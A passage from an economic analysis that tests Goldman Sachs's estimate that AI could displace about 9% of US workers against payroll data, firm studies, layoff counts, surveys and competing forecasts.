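| Peng, jobs AI can replace | 25,000 | Jobs missing from payroll growth |
| Peng, all jobs | 16,000 | The same, minus gains where AI assists workers |
| Affected industries, June 2026 | 11,000 | Jobs missing from growth in those industries |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | 5,000 | Cuts for which a company named AI as the reason |

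Peng's figures and the industry figure are net, because they measure employment against what it would otherwise have been. The 125,000 is gross and doesn't count any hiring that makes up for the losses. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees would normally have added ten in a year. It installs an AI system, dismisses 40 claims clerks, and hires 35 people to handle appeals and check the system's decisions, on top of its usual ten. It ends the year with 1,005 employees instead of 1,010, a net loss of five jobs, although 40 people have been displaced.

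A net figure can also exceed the number of displaced workers. If a second insurer dismisses nobody but leaves its ten new posts unfilled, the net loss is ten jobs even though nobody has been displaced.

Because of both errors, Peng's 25,000 could be above or below the true number of displaced workers. If losses and missed hiring followed the three-to-one split in Goldman's historical ratios, about 19,000 of the 25,000 would be displaced workers, or 15% of the yardstick. Displacement would match the yardstick only if replacement hiring hid another 106,000 displaced workers a month. That seems unlikely, because companies would have to be dismissing people and hiring others into the same occupations on a large scale.

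The official layoff rate can't confirm or rule out the estimate. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1.0% of payrolls. An extra 125,000 layoffs, equal to 8% of that total, would raise the monthly rate to about 1.1%, a change that normal variation could easily hide.

### Why a low early count doesn't refute the forecast

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose displacement follows the same path, and 1% of the 15 million workers lose their jobs in the first year, 2% in the second and 20% in the sixth. Employers would then displace 12,500 people a month in the first year, 25,000 in the second and 250,000 in the sixth. Goldman's current figures would fit the first or second year of such a transition.

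They would not fit the fourth year, when the pace would already be 125,000 a month. So if the ten years began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the mismatch is evidence against the estimate. But in Goldman's 2023 calculation, the ten years begin only when about half of businesses use the technology, and Peng's study of computers, as Lichtenberg reports, also suggests a long delay.

This defense of the estimate is reasonable, but anyone can defend a ten-year forecast against low early numbers by moving its starting date later. The defense weakens as adoption rises. If half of US workplaces had used AI regularly for several years and net job losses were still around 16,000 a month, a slow start would no longer explain why losses were below the forecast.

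### The December 2026 AI Adoption Tracker

Goldman regularly reports on AI adoption in its AI Adoption Tracker. In the 1 December 2026 edition, Sarah Dong and Briggs put the share of US establishments using AI at 25.0%, up 0.4 percentage points, according to Lichtenberg. The figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey.

In November 2025 the bureau broadened its question to cover AI use "in any business function", so earlier figures aren't comparable with later ones. A bakery that uses AI only to write its newsletter could have answered no to the old question, which was about using AI in production, but would have to answer yes to the new one. Much of the apparent jump from 9.3% in the summer of 2025 may therefore come from the change in wording.

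The 28.2% of establishments that expect to use AI within six months almost certainly include those already using it. Lichtenberg writes "another 28.2%", which would take the total above half. Six months earlier, businesses predicted adoption of about 22.7%, which was 2.3 points below the actual figure. A new forecast of 28.2% would continue the recent trend, while 53% would be a huge change. Because businesses have been underestimating how soon they would adopt AI, the real figure in mid-2027 may be somewhat higher than 28.2%.

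AI adoption varies widely by industry and workplace size. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Adoption growth has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expect to be using AI within six months. Because large workplaces each employ far more people, the share of Americans who work somewhere that uses AI must be well above 25%.

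But a firm can adopt AI long before it uses it enough to need fewer people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms were actively using AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but on average for only an hour and a half a week.

Dong and Briggs also compared parts of the economy with different rates of AI adoption. Where more businesses use AI, payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly and unemployment is higher, and the link is statistically significant. They see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers as a whole. Wilkins quotes Dong as writing that AI's effect on the labor market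 had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

A Goldman chart that circulated in late October suggested a similar link in industries outside technology, such as finance, telecoms and administrative services. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats a caution from the Financial Times that the data cover only the US, where employment may still be adjusting after the pandemic.

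The link is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence, but that doesn't establish that AI caused the unemployment. For example, an advertising agency that is losing clients has a strong reason to try AI to save money. It would appear in the data as an adopter with a shrinking staff, even if it would have cut the same jobs without AI.

### Construction jobs

AI has also created jobs, mostly in building the data centers that run it. Dong and Briggs estimate that since 2022, employment in the kinds of construction most exposed to data centers has grown by 319,000 more than broader construction trends would suggest. In the June edition, the figure was 212,000. The increase of 107,000 in six months averages about 18,000 jobs a month, more than the 11,000 a month that AI was then subtracting from the affected industries, according to Goldman's model.

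The 319,000 figure estimates extra employment rather than counting people building data centers. It would be too high if these contractors were busy for other reasons, such as building new factories. The work also ends when the data center is finished, and running one takes far fewer people than building it.

Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from the 319,000 construction jobs does not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoffs are a gross count of one kind of loss and the construction figure is a net gain above trend. Peng's estimate of 16,000 lost jobs a month also mostly excludes construction, as well as jobs created when people spend the extra income AI generates. AI's total effect on employment is therefore probably smaller than 16,000 lost jobs a month, and could even be positive. A net gain would not change the displacement estimate, because a graphic designer who loses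 her job counts as displaced however many electricians find work.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, compiles the best-known count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. In May 2026, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts, about 40% of that month's total. By October, the number of cuts blamed on AI had fallen to 1,265, the lowest of the year and close to Goldman's figure of 1,200.

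Changes in what AI can do don't easily explain a 97% drop in five months, since AI kept improving and more companies were using it. A few large companies can account for most of a month's announcements, so the monthly numbers vary a lot. Fashion probably matters too, since in the spring an executive could present layoffs as a sign that the company was ahead in AI. Market and economic conditions have since become the most common reason for the year's cuts, accounting for 130,531 by October.

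Even the May record was less than a third of 125,000. But counts of announced layoffs miss most of the ways a company can reduce its staff. Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's 208,000 leaves out hiring freezes, requests for new staff that never become job advertisements, and teams that shrink as people leave. Many small employers never announce layoffs.

Employers may also cite AI for job cuts when it hasn't taken over the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said in April that even if AI isn't replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". If a software company dismissed 500 people to help pay for AI chips, its announcement would mention AI. But those employees wouldn't be displaced in Goldman's sense, because the company would still need their work.

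Wilkins doubts the stated reasons because there is little evidence that AI saves companies much work. He cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, which found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people with heavy workloads may be the most likely to use AI, and a company that has just dismissed half a team will probably have the rest working longer.

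In a poll of 1,250 employed US adults, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). That share of the 161 million Americans with jobs would be 4.8 million people, or around 110,000 a month. This is close to the pace Goldman's estimate implies and about 20 times the monthly layoffs that companies have blamed on AI.

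The poll result is almost certainly too high. The Labor Department's survey found that 7.4 million people were displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025, so for the poll to be right, AI would have to account for about half of all displacement. The poll's 3% is also just 38 of 1,250 people. If 20 of them misread the question or blamed AI for a dismissal that had other causes, the estimate would fall by more than half. The poll misses people who lost a job to AI and were still out of work, but there are probably too few of them to offset these errors. In the same poll, 6% said they had taken a job that AI had created, twice the share who said they had lost a job to AI.

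### Young workers in payroll records

The strongest evidence that jobs exposed to AI have changed comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymous records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

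Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, a difference of 21 percentage points. For every 100 young people employed in each set of groups at the start, there were 89 in the exposed groups and 110 in the others at the end. The 19% gap mentioned earlier compares these two numbers, as 89 is 19% less than 110.

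Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't caused widespread job displacement, and cite a 2025 study by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab as consistent with this.

The most important result for Goldman's estimate is that the gap comes from hiring rather than separations. Since 2022, separation rates have fallen at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. If companies were pushing these workers out, the rate should have risen. In most of the 25 historical occupations Briggs studied, by contrast, separations did more than reduced hiring to shrink the workforce. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found signs of higher layoff rates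 among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

The researchers used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't be expected to produce this difference.

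Critics have proposed several other causes, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested them:

- **Interest rates.** Rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed groups unchanged, at about 18 points.
- **Remote work.** Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link with AI exposure weakens considerably once they account for working from home. In the payroll data it largely survives, perhaps because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.
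- **Education.** Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. In a sample that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.
- **The pandemic boom.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Only the first 13 points of that decline can be a return to normal.

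The education result is the most damaging of these, but it's difficult to interpret. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of AI's effect. The true figure plausibly lies between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates.

The other serious problem is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error of zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The payroll sample includes few firms with under ten employees, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small businesses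 it doesn't cover.

A rough calculation puts these results on the same scale as Goldman's estimate. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups employed 57% of the young workers in the sample. If those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, young workers would have about 12% more jobs. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs come to at most 1.2% of all employment, or 1.9 million nationwide. Scaling this down to match the Census Bureau's smaller gap gives about 300,000. Goldman's 3% for slower hiring equals 4.8 million jobs over the whole transition, so the Stanford results are compatible with that part of the estimate, but they provide almost no support for the 9%.

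Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in unemployment and didn't find it. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

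Both studies can be right. If a graduate who hoped to become an accountant manages a hotel reception desk instead, the payroll data include one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, but the household survey still counts her as employed. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest increase.

### Danish firms that adopted AI early

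Most US studies compare jobs that AI could affect, without knowing which employers use it. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), researchers at Denmark's central bank, had better data for *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. They matched an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in Denmark. They then identified firms that first used AI in 2023, estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, and measured how far employment had deviated from that trend by late 2025.

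Before 2023, employment at firms that later adopted AI and at other firms followed its earlier trend almost equally closely. Two years after adoption, employment at adopters had fallen about 6% further below its trend than at comparable firms without AI, and by late 2025 the gap was about 11%. The whole decline came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, where employment ended up about 15% below trend. A firm with 50 employees that had been on course for 56 would have had around 48.

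Here too the decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employment at adopters fell about 25% below trend in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 7% in others. The drop was larger among young university graduates. Large adopters also moved away from exposed jobs, but kept their total staff on trend by adding people in other jobs.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, because firms choose whether to adopt it. An owner who has decided to stop expanding may buy AI software as part of the same plan. About half of the adopters said AI wasn't yet profitable for them, which makes it a little less likely that the software was already doing the work of that many employees.

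They also find that employment has fallen in Danish industries that are highly exposed to AI, but that only about a quarter of this pattern can be traced to adoption. The rest arises because those industries contain more firms that are shrinking whether or not they use AI. If the US resembles Denmark in this respect, Goldman's tracker, which compares industries, greatly overstates AI's role in the weak employment it finds. The shrinking adopters in Denmark also employ too few people to affect total employment, although the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.

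### What employers report

*The employment impact of AI*, published by the OECD in December 2026, also finds no sign of widespread displacement in the 14 countries it covers. It draws on surveys of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. Among employers that use AI, 39% increased their staff over the past year, 11% reduced it, and more than 70% expect no cuts, according to Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026).

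These percentages count employers, not jobs. If 39 small companies each hire two people and one bank dismisses 500, most employers have grown, but there are 422 fewer jobs. Growing companies can also afford to experiment with AI, so AI may have nothing to do with their hiring. An employer that displaces its clerks but hires a larger number of salespeople still counts as having grown.

The OECD finds that AI appears to pose a greater risk to people who work for large employers. In Denmark, however, among firms that adopted AI, only the smaller ones shrank. This may be because large companies announce cuts and connect them with AI, while small firms don't replace workers who leave. A survey would then pick up the large companies' cuts more easily, while payroll records would capture both.

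Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

The executives' forecast implies that employment falls by 0.5% for each 1% gain in productivity. That happens to equal Goldman's lower displacement ratio, although the executives were predicting the net change in jobs, which should be smaller than the number of people displaced. The forecasts differ more on speed. Goldman's 15% productivity gain over ten years is about 1.4% a year, which is as much as the executives expect over three years. A 0.7% fall in US employment over three years would mean losing about 31,000 jobs a month, roughly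 double Peng's current figure.

### Goldman's international comparison

In August 2026, Goldman's economists looked for the same effects abroad in *Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?* Since the second half of 2022, job openings have grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the US. The clearest case is call centers, where employment has fallen 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). Employment in software publishing, advertising services and management consulting has also fallen well below trend.

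The same pattern in several countries makes explanations specific to the US, such as a change in American tax rules, less likely. It doesn't rule out causes the countries share. Companies in all three have been moving call center work to cheaper countries for decades, and software firms in many places hired too many people during the pandemic.

AI's effect on total employment is tiny. Sina's *高盛重磅研报：AI对总就业冲击极其有限，局限4大行业与初级岗位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says that across 800 occupations, 10% more exposure to AI was associated with only 0.1% slower job growth. According to Wilkins, Goldman's researchers wrote that the effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

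Call centers offer an early look at AI's effect on jobs because companies can already buy tools that can handle customers' questions. Call center job losses are at least as severe as those in Briggs's historical sample, where employment fell by an average of 25% in five years. Whether the 9% estimate comes true depends on how many other occupations have similar losses.

### An economy without a recession

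Briggs argues that companies will make most of their AI-related cuts when the economy slows. The labor market of 2026 isn't a test of this prediction, because layoffs have been exceptionally rare. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was about 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series, Lichtenberg reports. One week in mid-July had the fewest new claims since 1969.

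Unemployment claims measure layoffs, so they largely miss the change that Stanford's researchers found. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, or 3.4% of payrolls, and Goldman says the economy has a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment". Few layoffs help people who already have jobs, but slow hiring makes it hard to get a first one.

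In its 2027 outlook, Goldman expects this to continue for another year, with no recession and faster growth than most other forecasters predict. If Goldman is right, 2027 will provide little evidence about how companies that have AI respond to a downturn.

The November jobs report made that forecast look less secure. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The November drop is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, so employment may have grown slightly. The workforce is also growing slowly, so the economy needs few new jobs each month. But if hiring is already low, even a modest rise in layoffs could push up unemployment quickly.

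Data centers were one of the few strong areas. Contractors that do specialized work on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs in November, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added another 6,500. US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. A sharp fall in that spending could cause a recession by itself, and the first people to lose their jobs because of AI would be the workers who build its data centers and hardware. Companies short of money might also delay buying AI systems, so such a recession would be a poor test of whether recessions speed up automation.

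## Comparing the estimate with other forecasts

Published forecasts for US workers range from a gain of almost six million jobs to unemployment of 20%. They differ partly because forecasters count different things. Suppose AI displaces 90 people over ten years in a town with 1,000 workers. Twenty find the same kind of job with another employer, and 60 move into a different occupation. At the end of the ten years, four are still looking for work and six have stopped looking. Forecasters could correctly describe this as 9% of workers displaced, 6% changing occupation, a 1% fall in employment or a rise of 0.4 points in the unemployment rate.

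Goldman's 9% is the share of US workers AI could displace. Comparing it with another forecast requires knowing what that forecast measures, whether it subtracts new jobs, how many years it covers and how capable its author expects AI to become.

### What the main forecasts count

The forecast most like Goldman's comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers, or 7%, may have to change occupation by 2035. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast companies automate and how much automation reduces their need for workers.

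McKinsey's 11 million doesn't include a bookkeeper who moves from one accounts department to another, though Goldman would count her if she lost her first job because of technology. The two estimates would agree if about 11 of every 15 displaced workers had to change occupation, which seems plausible. But McKinsey also includes other kinds of automation, so AI accounts for only part of the 11 million.

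McKinsey's report also includes much larger estimates, in which automation could reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of 36 million jobs while growth elsewhere adds more than 40 million. Like the 300 million jobs in Goldman's 2023 paper, the 36 million is an amount of work, not how many people will be dismissed. The 40 million is harder to check because one of McKinsey's reasons for expecting growth is that AI will create jobs "we cannot yet imagine".

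McKinsey is more worried about getting people into the new jobs than about a shortage of jobs. About 770,000 workers a year would have to move to a different field, such as from retail to health care, which is 3.6 times the historical rate. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reports that slightly more people than that made such moves each year between 2019 and 2022, without lasting damage. This is only mildly reassuring, since the pandemic surge was short and many of those people moved because employers were desperate for staff.

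Credentials are the most common obstacle. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, gives the example of an administrative assistant, whose usual tasks make up about 58% of a project manager's work. Many employers still want project managers to have a degree and a professional certificate. The law requires a credential for 38% of growing jobs, and employers prefer one for another 47%. If employers dropped some of those preferences, displaced workers could find jobs sooner, and the same number of displacements would add less to unemployment.

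In June 2026 Daron Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he expected limited net job losses within five years, of "less than two to four percent". That is at most 3.2 million to 6.4 million jobs, or an average of 54,000 to 107,000 a month, several times the 16,000 a month that Elsie Peng estimated for early 2026. He thought customer service and back-office workers, eight or nine million people in all, were the most vulnerable. Even with no gains elsewhere, those groups would have to lose more than a third of their jobs for the net loss to reach 2%.

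Acemoglu expects a much smaller productivity gain than Briggs, but he is more pessimistic about total employment. Briggs thinks new jobs will eventually absorb all the displaced workers, while Acemoglu expects larger net job losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of making them more useful.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known high forecast in May 2025. According to Lichtenberg, he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Even a rise to 10% from November 2026's rate of 4.0% would mean ten million more people unemployed at the same time. If each of them took a year to find work, employers would have to displace about 850,000 people a month, almost seven times the average pace in Goldman's estimate.

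Academic economists expect far less displacement than Goldman Sachs does. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy and 401 members of the public. The median economist forecast unemployment of 5% in 2030. That forecast rose to only 6% in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, including all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

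The same economists expected more people to stop looking for work. They forecast that 61.5% of adults would be in the labor force in 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 59.3% if it progresses rapidly. Combined with their unemployment forecasts and an adult population of about 270 million, those shares imply roughly seven million fewer people in work under rapid progress than under slow progress. That reduction would exceed Acemoglu's ceiling, even though these economists expect little unemployment.

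The official projection is the most optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show the US gaining 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, growth of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. The bureau projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 752,100, or 4.0%, a small decline for a group in which, according to Catlin, automation could take over 80% of working hours.

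In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it assumes productivity and technology will advance as they have in the past, and adjusts for AI only where there is convincing evidence. The bureau says its projections are not intended as a forecast. They are best read as describing the next decade if AI proves no more disruptive than computers were. Goldman's estimate doesn't contradict them, because 15 million people could lose jobs while employers created 21 million others.

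The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do and gives no figure for jobs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

| Forecast | What it counts | Gross or net | Period | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About 9% of workers, or 15 million, displaced | Gross | About ten years of adoption | Raises productivity by 15% and displaces workers as earlier technology did |
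| McKinsey (Ramírez and colleagues) | 6–16 million people changing occupation | Gross | To 2035 | Spreads at an uncertain speed while other work keeps growing |
| Acemoglu | Less than 2–4% of jobs lost | Net | Five years from June 2026 | Lacks reliable, easy-to-use applications outside programming |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost | Not stated | One to five years from May 2025 | Soon able to do most junior office work |
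| Amodei | Unemployment of 10–20% | Net, as a stock | One to five years from May 2025 | The same |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Unemployment of 5%, or 6% with rapid AI progress | Net, as a stock | 2030 | 14% chance of rapid progress |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 5.9 million more jobs | Net | 2025–2035 | Technology advances at its historical pace |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | No job figure | – | Before 2028 | 35–65% chance that it can do all white-collar work |

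### Why some researchers expect smaller losses

Neil Thompson argues that ability is only the first of several conditions for automating a task, though he doesn't dispute that AI is improving fast. AI must also have the information it needs, and using it must cost less than paying a person. Suppose an insurer's employees do 100 kinds of task and AI is capable of 60 of them. If the company can supply the right information for half of those 60, and AI costs less than employees for half of the remaining 30, it automates 15. Doubling AI's ability can't double that number unless the other conditions improve too.

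The argument is convincing about the next few years but weaker over ten years, because the cost of using AI has been falling and companies are already connecting it to their records. Thompson accepts part of this objection. He compares AI to a rising tide, which people can see coming, rather than a sudden wave, but adds that a tide can also rise fast.

Thompson also rejects the idea that automating 30% of a job removes 30% of the workers. In his examples, taxi drivers became more numerous and lower paid after the hardest part of their job was automated, while proofreaders became fewer and higher paid after the easiest part of theirs was. Goldman's ratio is an average across cases like these, and nobody knows yet which kind AI will produce more of. Thompson gives no forecast for total employment and says it is too early to know whether to expect a lot of unemployment.

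Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the work around each task to grow. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun gets bigger. The meat is the core task, such as writing a report, and the bun is the checking and supervision that AI makes necessary.

How many jobs this saves depends on how long the checking takes. Suppose a translator needs ten hours for a technical manual. If she spends nine hours correcting an AI draft instead, her job hardly changes. If she spends four, she can finish two and a half times as many manuals, and her agency will need fewer translators unless it gets many more orders. Checking should take less time as AI makes fewer mistakes, so Narayanan's argument is stronger for 2027 than for 2035.

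Amodei has since made an argument about demand himself. Fortune reported in May 2026 that he said if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power had more uses. A lawyer who does only a tenth of the work on each contract could handle ten times as many contracts. But to keep every lawyer busy, clients would have to want ten times as many, and AI would have to remain unable to do the last tenth of the work. The remark doesn't contradict Amodei's forecast if AI eventually does that tenth as well.

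### Why others expect much larger losses

Goldman's ratio comes from technologies that took over some tasks while people moved to others. If AI can also do the tasks that people would move to, the ratio no longer applies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls people who expect something like this "the alarmed". They think that more computing power, better training methods and access to more software will soon let AI do the full range of white-collar work.

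The AI Futures Project gives the clearest dates for this view. Its November update relies heavily on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, progress could keep accelerating.

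The forecasters used several methods to predict when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. The results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, and all the forecasters expect that point to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them extend recent trends and several use data about the same company. METR would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times its historical rate.

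AI that can do all white-collar work would displace workers only once employers used it, but many people would be at risk. By Karger and colleagues' figures, business and analytical jobs employ about 20% of the US labor force, or 35 million people. If employers replaced half of these workers with AI, they would displace more people than Goldman expects in its ten-year transition. Over three years, that would be nearly 500,000 people a month.

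Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as small tasks of varying complexity, with technology automating more complex ones over time. In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of what people can do and AI reaches it.

In their model, wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in the buildings and equipment workers need. For example, if AI displaced a million office workers in a year, but the hospitals and workshops that could employ them took five years to build, they would have to compete for jobs in existing ones. The speed of automation therefore matters even if there is enough work for everyone in the long run.

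Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes further and assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which the economy could grow without. As computing power expands, companies automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, Restrepo reasons that most jobs are not important enough to bother replacing.

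In Restrepo's model, people could therefore keep working, but their wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labor's share of national income would fall towards zero, though pay wouldn't necessarily fall. If total pay stayed at $15 trillion while the economy grew from $30 trillion to $1,500 trillion, labor's share would fall from 50% to 1% without making workers poorer. But they would receive almost none of the growth, and a count of displaced workers wouldn't show this.

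In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo for defining artificial general intelligence in economic terms, which makes its effects easier to study. Thompson's interest in the model shows that someone can expect slow adoption and still take full automation seriously. Neither Restrepo nor Korinek and Suh predict when full automation will happen, so their models offer little evidence on whether Goldman's figure is right for the next ten years.

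### The assumptions that matter most

The forecasts disagree about how capable AI will become, and how soon. The economists in the survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average, while the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by 2028. The definitions differ, since the economists' scenario also requires capable robots. The economists also answered before March 2026, so they hadn't seen most of that year's gains in what AI can do.

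But raising the economists' 14% wouldn't bring their forecast close to Amodei's, because they expected only 6% unemployment even with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found that differences between the AI scenarios accounted for about 5% of the variation in economists' forecasts of economic growth for 2030. The other 95% would remain even if everyone knew which scenario would happen, and most of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. This result is for growth, not jobs, but it suggests that better information about AI's abilities would settle less of the disagreement than one might expect.

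AI's effect on employment depends a lot on how much more customers buy when AI makes something cheaper. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labor market in which employers can fill jobs with AI workers as well as people. AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers bought little more at lower prices, and almost nothing when they bought a lot more. It ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much work AI will do and still differ by 12 million in how many people they expect to be unemployed.

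The simulation also produced a pattern like the one in recent US data. When AI cost about as much as a person, employers stopped dismissing people, and all of the displacement came from jobs they filled with AI. The simulation can't show how strongly real customers will respond to lower prices. Their response probably varies by occupation, since people may want far more software if it becomes cheaper, but few would want many more tax returns.

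Goldman doesn't model any of this directly. By using its ratio, it assumes that customers will respond to savings from AI about as they did to savings from earlier technologies, and that people will again be better than machines at enough of the new work. If AI can do that work too, the 9% could be far too low. If companies can't supply the information AI needs, or have to spend most of the time saved on checking its output, the productivity gain will be smaller and 9% will be too high.

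### Forecasters' records so far

No forecaster has a long record on AI and jobs, but early results show faster AI progress and smaller job losses than expected. The AI Futures Project's model underestimated the pace of progress. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive version gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as it apparently was. The group had already shortened its timelines in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

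Company managers have overestimated job losses from AI. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction over the next year. By contrast, businesses answering the Census Bureau's survey adopted AI slightly faster than they had predicted. These results support Thompson's view that companies can start using a capable technology well before they need fewer people.

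Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. The earliest date in his range has passed with unemployment close to 4%. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since late 2022, a serious decline but far less than half.

McKinsey's 2023 forecast of 12 million occupation changes by 2030 also cannot be fully checked yet. The total is close to the new estimate, as Gioino notes, but the new estimate runs to 2035, so McKinsey now expects a slower pace. Official projections can underestimate the effects of technology, as they did with the decline in bank tellers after 2016.

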